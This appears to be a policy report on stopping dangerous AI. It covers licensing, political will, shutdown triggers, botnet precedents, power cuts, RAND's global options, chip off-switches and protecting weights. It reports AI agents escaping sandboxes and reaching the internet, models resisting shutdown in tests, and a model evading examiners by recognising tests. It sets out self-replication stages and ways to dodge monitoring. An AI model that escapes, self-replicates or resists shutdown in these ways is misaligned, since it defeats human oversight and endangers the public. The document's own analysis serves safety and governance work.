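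CNA quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying after the GPT-5.6 request that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". Officials who choose which 20 companies get the best model first can reward their friends and hold back their friends' competitors. The simplest safeguard is for officials to say what protections a customer needs and let anyone who has them apply. Officials could not have set this up overnight in June, but the government had been discussing GPT-5.6 with OpenAI for about a month.

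Thierer points out that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the restrictions might put American developers at a disadvantage without removing the danger. He compares AI with commercial drones, a market he thinks the United States lost to China through years of paperwork. The comparison is more relevant to rules that delay every product than to an emergency power that officials might use once in several years. But a company choosing where to build a data centre might reasonably worry about a government that could close it without warning.

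Bill Gates thinks the discussion is premature. In an NBC News interview that Giella quotes, he said that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that he would rather see policymakers require monitoring. Officials do need monitoring, but if Gates is right that people can still shut these systems down, a legal power to order a shutdown would be most useful now and much less useful once systems could resist.

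### Asking permission first

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by making companies get a licence before they deploy a model. The model would then stay off until the company had shown that it was safe enough, even if officials were busy, confused or afraid to act. A stop power would leave a dangerous system running in that situation, because the system runs until officials find a reason to halt it. Governments already license new drugs and aircraft this way, largely to find defects before they kill anyone.

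Licensing also makes an AI system easier to stop later, because officials can suspend the licence, as California did with Cruise's permits. Officials would know who ran each licensed system, and the licence could require the company to keep a working off-switch and a backup service.

The two methods could also work together. Suppose licensing examiners catch half of all dangerous systems, and officials stop 41% of the rest after deployment, which is the chance that four steps all succeed if each succeeds 80% of the time. Together they would stop about 70% of dangerous systems. This assumes that the systems examiners miss are no harder to catch later, but a system that behaved well because it recognised the examination might also hide its aims from later monitors.

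The case against licensing is that it restricts every developer to stop a few dangerous systems. It is a fairly extraordinary measure by Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, because it acts before any harm happens. Licensing could also protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and a long wait, from smaller competitors. A mistaken refusal would deprive people of a useful system indefinitely, and few of them would know what they had missed. A licensing office would need clear tests and deadlines, and companies would need a right to appeal.

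A licence to deploy also would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July hacking. A law would cover such a model only if it required permission to train it, or to give it tools and network access inside the company. The new executive order moves away from such requirements, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not include them.

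## Whether those with the power would use it

An official can know that an AI system is dangerous, have the legal power to stop it, and still leave it running. Stopping it might anger the people who use it, cost companies money or help a rival country. Optimists expect these worries to fade as the danger becomes easier to see. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the risk of AI wiping out humanity was pretty high, but that the higher it got, the more likely humanity was to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

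Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a supplement to their book, that each group with power expects another to solve the problem. They say they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry tell them regulation will solve the problem. They add that politicians who want to win a race to superintelligence are assuming engineers will solve the technical problem, because otherwise nobody can win.

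They wrote this about a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and part of it was still true in December 2026. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, while the government was asking companies to hire their own auditors. But some companies and politicians did act during the year, and their record better shows when people use the power they have.

### The pauses of 2026

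OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026 without a government order. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and lasted two weeks, although OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software the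 company relied on, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

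These decisions are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI gave up training time and a new product while its rivals were still releasing models. The September pause was also useful because OpenAI learned of routes out of the research environments.

But the pauses were short, and OpenAI itself decided what it had to fix and when it had fixed enough. The pauses also mostly affected work inside the companies, so customers kept the products they already had. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use every day would cost a company much more.

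### Newsom's change of mind

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's shutdown bill in 2024, he wrote that it might hold back innovation that served the public. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he also agreed the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. After the attacks of 2026, he wanted the state itself to have the power to order a shutdown.

On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Three days later, Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that he was "ready to go" but wanted the legislature's leaders to agree before he called a special session. The state was also using its existing powers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous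 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that, in the same week as the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

Newsom's change of mind supports the rally argument, but acting had also become easier. Several of the largest developers fought the 2024 bill, but more of the industry has since accepted outside evaluation. The public was worried too. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which a majority, Trump voters included, wanted an immediate halt to developing superintelligence. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, so he had good reason to listen. It is less clear what he would have done if the public had been calm and the companies united against him.

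### Trump's refusals and openings

President Trump initially rejected new rules in response to the same events. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported on 14 September that he thought a smart president was all the protection the country needed. The same month, he told a Los Angeles audience by telephone that AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Before a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

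His tone changed after his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he told an interviewer he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Later that month he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

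A president who dislikes rules may still be willing to stop a particular system, as the June order against Anthropic showed. But he resisted a law that would set out when he and the companies must act. Without such a law, the response to a misaligned system depends heavily on whether the president believes the warning, and a president who has called an AI takeover a hoax would presumably be hard to convince.

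### Promises that nobody can enforce

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for advanced AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord's commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering giving it legal force.

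Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance, though missing either date would not break any law.

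A federal task force may put more pressure on the companies. In October, it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that remember the June order may take the warning seriously. But a company deciding whether to admit to an unexpected failure would still have to guess how officials would treat it.

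Companies can also abandon promises they make to themselves. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a rationale, since a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but it also means Anthropic gave in to the competitive pressure the pledge was supposed to withstand.

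Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its work six months later, even though its promise was weaker. An official trying to predict what the company would do in a crisis would learn more from what it gives up after a failure than from its policy's current wording.

### Systems that people do not want to lose

Even an order from the president can take months to carry out when people depend on an AI system. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, he gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of his announcement.

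The order came from a quarrel over contract terms, and nobody was claiming that Claude had become dangerous. The department therefore had less reason to hurry than it would with a misaligned system. But commanders in the middle of a war would probably ask for a delay even if the system were misaligned, because they would know which operations they were about to disrupt, while the danger from the system might still be disputed.

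Consumers can resist as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some compared its removal to losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

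OpenAI reversed its decision when the change was sudden and kept to it once most people had moved on. That is encouraging for planned retirements, but an emergency stop would be more like the first attempt. OpenAI could also offer a replacement both times. If every leading model shared a fault, officials would have no replacement to offer and would be in a similar position to the benefits minister who could not suspend her ministry's system.

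### Rivalry between the United States and China

A government may also keep a dangerous system running because it fears that stopping it would help a rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead". He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. An official who believes this will see a long pause at an American company as a risk to national security.

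Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model no one can control gives its owner no lasting advantage in a race, so a government that was certain it had one would have its own reasons to switch it off. But officials will rarely be certain. They are more likely to hear that a useful system has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a rival has one nearly as good.

In September the two governments agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. An alert might make it easier to stop a system, because a government would worry less about falling behind if it knew its rival had found the same fault.

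When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. China's state news agency said Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have not said which operations count as major or how much a human has to do. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day from an AI's list might satisfy the agreement without checking any of them properly.

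Meanwhile, the two countries kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In September, the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about accidents and to keep people involved in decisions about war, but neither has agreed to stop anything.

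### Money and persuasion

AI companies and their investors can also influence whether officials act. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

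It is hard to tell how much this money changes. Newsom's 2024 veto followed industry opposition, but he gave other reasons for it. Trump became more open to rules after his party did badly in an election, which suggests voters can outweigh donors on an issue they care about. Lobbying is probably most effective on details few voters follow, such as which incidents a company has to report, and those details can determine whether officials ever have grounds to order a stop.

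AI systems might eventually do some of the persuading themselves. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, though they could discount these donations as they did those in earlier experiments. A minister's situation also differs greatly from a donor's, because a minister has advisers, opponents and time to reconsider. But a close vote can be changed with little persuasion. If 55 members of a 100-seat senate support a stop, it fails once six of them change their minds.

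A system might not need to argue against its own shutdown, because its users might oppose it themselves. GPT-4o's users campaigned for its return because they liked it, and nobody has shown that the model organised the campaign.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials are more likely to act if they have decided beforehand what would require action. They can debate a rule calmly when they don't yet know whose product it will affect. Once the specified event happens, the burden is on the people who want to keep the system running to argue for an exception, rather than on the people who want to stop it.

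A trigger might have helped OpenAI in June, when its staff let a hacking test continue after finding that agents were exchanging messages. The company could have had a rule that any test stops when agents gain administrator access or communicate without permission, and restarts only after someone outside the team has reviewed it. Under that rule, staff would have had to stop the test once they saw the messages, without judging how serious they were.

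California's November recommendations would let state officials order a halt when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. The order would take effect at once, even if the developer challenged it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards. These conditions could make a cautious official more willing to act, since a mistaken order would be narrow and temporary. But two officials could easily disagree about whether evidence was compelling. A trigger based on an event, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, would leave less room for disagreement.

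A second recommendation would give the state a standby power to cap the use of AI to build better AI once this created a material risk of catastrophe. The report advised against imposing a cap immediately, but AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, argues that the cap should start now because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. Whether to wait depends on how much warning one expects. Waiting adds little risk if smaller failures will come first, as they did in 2026, but could do great harm if the first clear sign of danger comes too late for the state to act.

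Anthropic's old pledge to pause was a trigger agreed in advance, and the company removed it. A legislature could also repeal a trigger written into law, but it would have to do so in public.

### Slowing down together

In a September essay, Amodei called for slower gains in capability across the industry, and the heads of several rival companies endorsed it. Coordination matters because how much a company loses by pausing depends on what its competitors do.

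Suppose a month's pause costs a company $2 billion if its rivals pause too, and $10 billion if they carry on and take its customers. Carrying on would cost the company an average of $5 billion in accidents and lawsuits. Pausing is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rivals are more than 62.5% likely to pause. Every company could prefer a joint pause and still carry on because none trusted the others enough.

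Outside evaluators could help by confirming that each company had paused as agreed, but not if most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. A company that expected to lose only $1 billion from an accident would carry on even if it were sure that every rival would pause, so a government would have to order it to stop.

Competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Townhall mentions an industry request for an exemption and calls it dubious. It suggests that companies instead commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving users, which would leave less for AI that builds its own successors. It cites an estimate that the leading developers now use less than 40% for this. Evaluators could check how computing power is used more easily than they could check a promise to be careful. However, the commitment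 would do little about a dangerous model already serving users.

### A treaty to halt development

MIRI wants governments to go much further. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

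The two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. A hidden group of 16 chips would therefore need about five years to reach the banned amount, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find it, while a group of 1,000 would need about a month.

Verification would depend mostly on counting chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments could compare factory records with what inspectors find, watch power use and satellite images, and protect employees who report violations. Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to trace. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, because China is building its own chip industry and, according to Bessent, is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed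 to buy.

Better methods could make a small number of chips more dangerous, so the draft would also restrict some kinds of research. Research would be much harder to check than a building full of processors, and many people would oppose limits on what scientists may study even if they supported the rest of the draft.

The treaty requires far more than Trump and Xi agreed to in Shenzhen, where they did not settle how to verify even a short promise about military decisions. Their alert channel might still be a useful start. If each government reported real incidents through it and found the other's reports accurate, they would have some reason to trust a larger agreement.

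### Keeping people who can take over

The fallbacks Perez recommends, such as keeping enough staff to work without the AI, also affect whether anyone would be willing to stop it.

Suppose an AI system that may be dangerous would do $100 million of harm if it is and is left running, and suspending it would cost $50 million because nothing else can do its work. An official who weighs the two will suspend it only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 50%. If trained staff and an older system can keep the essential work going, so that a suspension costs $10 million, an official with the same courage and legal powers will suspend it if the chance is above 10%.

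In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that, according to Frudd, would preserve human judgement and skills as the US military adopts AI. Congress had not passed either by late November.

The savings from cutting staff appear in every annual budget, while caseworkers kept as a fallback may not be needed for years, so a finance ministry will see them as waste. Regular drills would give them something to do and show whether the fallback works. A benefits office that switched off its AI for one day a month would soon learn how many urgent claims its staff could handle, and its minister would have a realistic idea of how disruptive a longer suspension would be.

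## Whether a stop would take effect

A minister with good evidence, clear legal power and the will to use it still has to get the system shut down on every computer that runs it. That may take only a letter to one company, or it may require finding an unknown number of copies.

### Four places a system could be running

| Where the system runs | Who must act | What could still be running afterwards |
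|---|---|---|
| On one company's servers | The developer, and any cloud company that also sells access to the model | Payments, messages and programs the system had already set going |
| As agents spread over many clouds and accounts | Every model provider, cloud company and account holder involved | Any agent whose host nobody has identified |
| As an open-weight model that people have downloaded | Everyone who runs a copy | Copies whose operators refuse, live abroad or never hear of the order |
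| From weights copied without permission | Whoever can find the copy, then the owner of the computers it uses | Every copy nobody has found |

The June order against Anthropic was the easiest of these cases, but switching off a hosted model does not undo what it has already done. Suppose an agent had rented a server and started a simple trading program on it. The program doesn't need AI to run, so it would keep trading until someone found it in the agent's records and stopped it.

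Agents spread over many accounts are harder to stop because each company sees only its own part. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes a system that arranges to run on somebody else's hardware. It might pay for the service or hide in an account without the owner noticing. Aguirre concludes that nobody could then unplug it, though the hardware's owner still could after learning that the system was there.

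Nobody can recall an open-weight model. A website can take down the files, which slows new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies. If 10,000 people run a dangerous model and 99% of them obey an order to stop, 100 copies are still running. That might be good enough if each copy does a little harm, but not if a single copy could cause a disaster.

Still, some of the people running those copies could be persuaded to stop. Someone who learns that a model is sabotaging her work has her own reason to switch it off. The largest open-weight models also need expensive servers, which many users rent, so an order to the big hosting companies could end much of their use.

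A stop would be hardest to enforce against copied weights, because the holder is unknown and has probably broken the law already. The holder might be a criminal, a foreign government or the system itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, among its research questions, how far AI could spread before an off-switch became infeasible, and nobody has a good answer yet.

### Rivals the order does not bind

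An order to one American developer would not stop its foreign rivals or affect open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In 2024 it had estimated a gap of about a year. Both estimates rely on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of models whose developers train them with the benchmarks in mind.

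If officials stop a model because of what it can do, a three-month gap means anyone might be able to download a comparable model soon afterwards. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains the longer trend, in which the cost of reproducing a capability falls after one company demonstrates it, as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads, so more and more people find it worth acquiring.

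A misaligned system is dangerous because of what it is trying to do as well as what it can do. Grounding a plane with faulty controls makes flying safer even if other companies sell planes that are just as fast. Similarly, stopping a misaligned model removes one danger even if a rival's model is equally capable, provided the rival's model does not have the same fault. Both models might have the fault if the companies used the same flawed training method. A model trained on another model's answers, a method known as distillation, might also pick up some of that model's faults.

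### Whether a system could spread by itself

In tests, some models have resisted shutdown, but such tests are artificial. That behaviour would matter much more in a system that could also copy itself to new computers.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on the skills they would need to replicate themselves. It divided self-replication into four parts: getting money and computing power, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and staying there. It had 86 tasks in 20 groups. With ten tries at each task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the groups, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

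Later in 2025, AISI reported that leading models' success rate on such tasks had risen from under 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

One reason for caution is that a system has to complete all the parts in a row. If it had a 60% chance at each of four parts, it would complete the whole sequence about 13% of the time. But with twenty independent attempts, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, although each failure might alert somebody.

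AISI's results predate the models of 2026, including the agents that reached Hugging Face. Some specialists blame that attack mostly on poor security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI, told Gulf News that it showed negligence rather than an extraordinarily capable AI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the security around the agents extremely lax. If they are right, one of the best-funded companies in the industry neglected ordinary precautions.

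### What police learned from botnets

Police have already had to stop unwanted software on many machines they did not own. Criminals used a program called Coreflood to steal banking passwords, and by 2011 it had infected more than two million computers. The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that take orders from whoever controls the network.

In April 2011 the US Justice Department sued thirteen unidentified defendants, and a federal court in Connecticut allowed the department to take over the network. The FBI seized five control servers and 29 internet domain names. When infected computers in the United States requested instructions, a substitute server sent the program a command to stop. Within about ten days, daily requests from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000.

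The program started again whenever an infected computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the instruction until owners removed the program. Officials deleted nothing from private computers at first, and later removed the program only for owners who agreed in writing.

The Coreflood case is an encouraging precedent for a court that has to act against software before anyone knows who is behind it. It would apply well to AI agents that send every decision to a hosted model. These agents depend on the model's provider, much as Coreflood depended on its control servers, so the provider can cut off thousands of them at once.

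An agent that carries its own copy of a model has no central point to shut down. The botnet Gameover Zeus passed instructions from one infected machine to another, and disrupting it in 2014 took security firms and police from about ten countries. Even a successful takedown may not last. Police took over another botnet, Emotet, in January 2021, and criminals had rebuilt it by November.

Coreflood also had a stop command that investigators could find and use. An AI system able to rewrite its own software might remove such a command. The Justice Department sued people who were committing fraud, so a judge might have to decide whether the same law applied to an AI system that no person was directing.

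### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

In July 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm crashed computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, banks and government offices. Many organisations had no other way to work. A sudden order to shut down a widely used AI system could cause similar disruption.

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to come to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely explain what a safe state is. The answer depends on what the system does. A chatbot is safe when it is off, but an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders may be safe only after pharmacists have a list of what it has ordered and what each patient is due next.

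An order for the hospital could therefore have stages:

1. At once, the hospital revokes the agent's power to place or change orders, but staff can still read its records.
2. Within an hour, pharmacists take over urgent prescriptions from a printed list.
3. By the end of the day, they have checked the rest, and the hospital disconnects the agent.
4. Investigators keep a copy of its records before anyone restarts it.

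A staged shutdown takes time, during which the system may still be doing harm. Suppose an immediate shutdown would cause $40 million of disruption, while a six-hour staged one would cause $5 million. The staged shutdown is better only if the system does less than about $5.8 million of damage an hour during those six hours. The first stage should therefore remove the system's most dangerous powers, even if the machine stays on. Removing them first also denies a system that would resist shutdown the hours it would need to do so.

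Companies could carry out a shutdown order only if they had built their systems to allow it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to build their systems this way, with fines of up to $2 million a day for violations, according to Reason.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against putting AI chips in the same data centre building as other important computers, because unplugging the whole building would stop both. If they have to share a building, staff could unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors could check this with cameras.

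### Cutting the power

Turing's idea of turning off the power would be hard to carry out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly enough.

The measure is meant for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. A weaker system would not justify it, and a much stronger one might have spread too widely. Even in this middle case, officials might struggle to find the building where the agent runs, and several laws and agencies might be involved. The building would probably also have backup power. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid.

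If a utility disconnected a data centre, the backup generators might start and keep the servers running. Somebody at the site would have to switch the servers off, and if the company refused, Colgan and colleagues think officials would in practice have to go to court. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Legislators could fix part of this by specifying in advance which court hears the case and how soon, and by requiring data centres to include their generators in the shutdown plan.

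### RAND's options for a global emergency

The worst case is an AI that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do about such an AI alone and at short notice. He describes the harm such measures would cause but gives no dollar figures.

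| Option | How it would work | Why it might fail | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the ground damage electronics below | Buildings shield the computers inside them | Wrecked power and telephone networks, and perhaps nuclear retaliation |
| Internet shutdown | Operators disable routing or the address system, or disconnect cables | Traffic has many other routes, and many operators are abroad | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and armed forces |
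| "Digital vermin" | Programs copy themselves and use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI might adapt and delete them | Ordinary users would lose computing power too |
| Hunter-killer AI | A second AI finds the first and deletes it | Limits that keep it under control may make it too weak | People might lose control of it as well |

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse is the least attractive option. A strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, so covering the mainland United States would take about 50 to 100 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. They would also deprive survivors of the electricity and communications needed to fight whatever remained of the AI.

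Shutting down the internet through the domain name system would be slow and might not stop an AI. The system turns names into the numerical addresses computers use. A shutdown looks more practical here because only twelve organisations run the root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers store copies of the addresses, so most of the internet would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", one that a capable AI might not have.

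Physically disconnecting the internet would be slower and less complete. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would keep working. Any shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from each machine.

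Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than other methods, partly because a government could run a hunter-killer AI on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to rely on computing power it could steal. But nobody has built a hunter-killer AI, and a government that could reliably control such a powerful agent might not have had a rogue AI to stop in the first place.

His main conclusion is that none of these options is reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. Where officials know which machines to target, he expects local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to do less damage. His study did not assess them, and Colgan and colleagues' findings suggest that they need a good deal of preparation too.

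### Duties on cloud companies

Most people who want to run a large model have to rent or buy specialised chips, so the companies that own those chips are well placed to stop the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI by how close they are to working. Cloud companies can already suspend an account or refuse to run a model, and their billing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

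Cloud providers could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. A US executive order of 2023 called for such checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Identity checks were one of the things that stopped models in AISI's tests, so they address a weakness of AI agents.

A customer can get around these reporting rules by dividing the work. If each company reports anyone who rents more than 1,000 chips, a customer could rent 500 from each of four companies and have 2,000 without being reported. The companies would notice only if they shared information. The rules would also miss a customer who owns her chips or rents them in a country without such rules.

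Software can also help cloud companies guess what a customer is doing. In one study that Ansari describes, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has properly tested this method against people trying to disguise their work. An escaped system would also mainly need to run rather than train, so its activity might look like any other paying customer's.

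### Tracking chips

Governments could keep a register of advanced chips and check where they are. One way is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. If the owner says the chip is in Texas, but its reply reaches a server in Virginia too quickly for that distance or after a suspicious delay, an inspector has a reason to visit.

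Neither this check nor the power monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty shows what the computers are doing, because a climate simulation can use as much power as an AI. Tracking is therefore most useful for finding a large hidden site, and would help much less with a few copies of a stolen model on ordinary rented servers.

### Off-switches inside chips

A chip could also refuse to work without permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into every AI chip, each of which controls some essential part of its work:

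1. When the chip starts up, every block has an allowance of zero, so the chip cannot calculate properly.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to an authority, such as a regulator.
3. If the authority approves, it returns a licence with a digital signature that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. At zero, the block stops working again.

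The chip stops when its licence expires because an "off" signal might not reach a stolen chip hidden in a shielded room. The random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old licence.

The large number of blocks makes tampering difficult. An attacker who could disable any one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disabling 10,000 in a row. According to Petrie, that many blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100. But this advantage disappears if all the blocks share a weakness. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could approve every chip that relied on it, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring several parties to sign together.

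Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips keep working if the connection to the authority fails. But a misaligned system on those chips could also keep working for days after the authority refused to renew the licence. A licence that lasted an hour would stop it sooner, but a cut cable could then shut down a hospital's computers the same afternoon.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a gentler design, in which chips normally run at full speed but people can slow them gradually, using controls the AI cannot reach. Officials could then stop an AI in stages, while essential services continued at a reduced rate. Throttling would do little to stop an agent whose next harmful act needs hardly any computation, such as sending a password to an accomplice.

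None of this would help soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such hardware, and about four more years to get it into wide use. If they had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the hardware would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would still work without a licence. The plan also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true by then.

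Many countries would refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off, and governments would find it hard to negotiate an agreement to share that power. The off switch would also become a target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use it to shut down other AI systems, possibly including those defending against it.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

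Protecting the weights keeps a hosted model in the first row of the table, where one company can stop it. This is perhaps the most valuable measure, because no later order can bring back a copy that has got out.

One cheap protection is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the model. Written answers take up little space, but the weights of a large model may fill a terabyte or more. If only a gigabyte an hour can leave, copying a terabyte would take about six weeks, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had adopted limits of this kind.

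RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a much stricter design. It divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND says builders could make such a centre today with proven technology. But it would have few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on who could enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects. The design removes the outside connections an agent needs to book flights and answer email.

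Protection against theft also does not help with models that companies publish on purpose. To keep the ability to stop such a model, a government would have to decide before its release whether the model was too dangerous to publish. The government would be asking a company to give up openness that many researchers value, based on tests that the model might have recognised as tests.

### Plans that people have rehearsed

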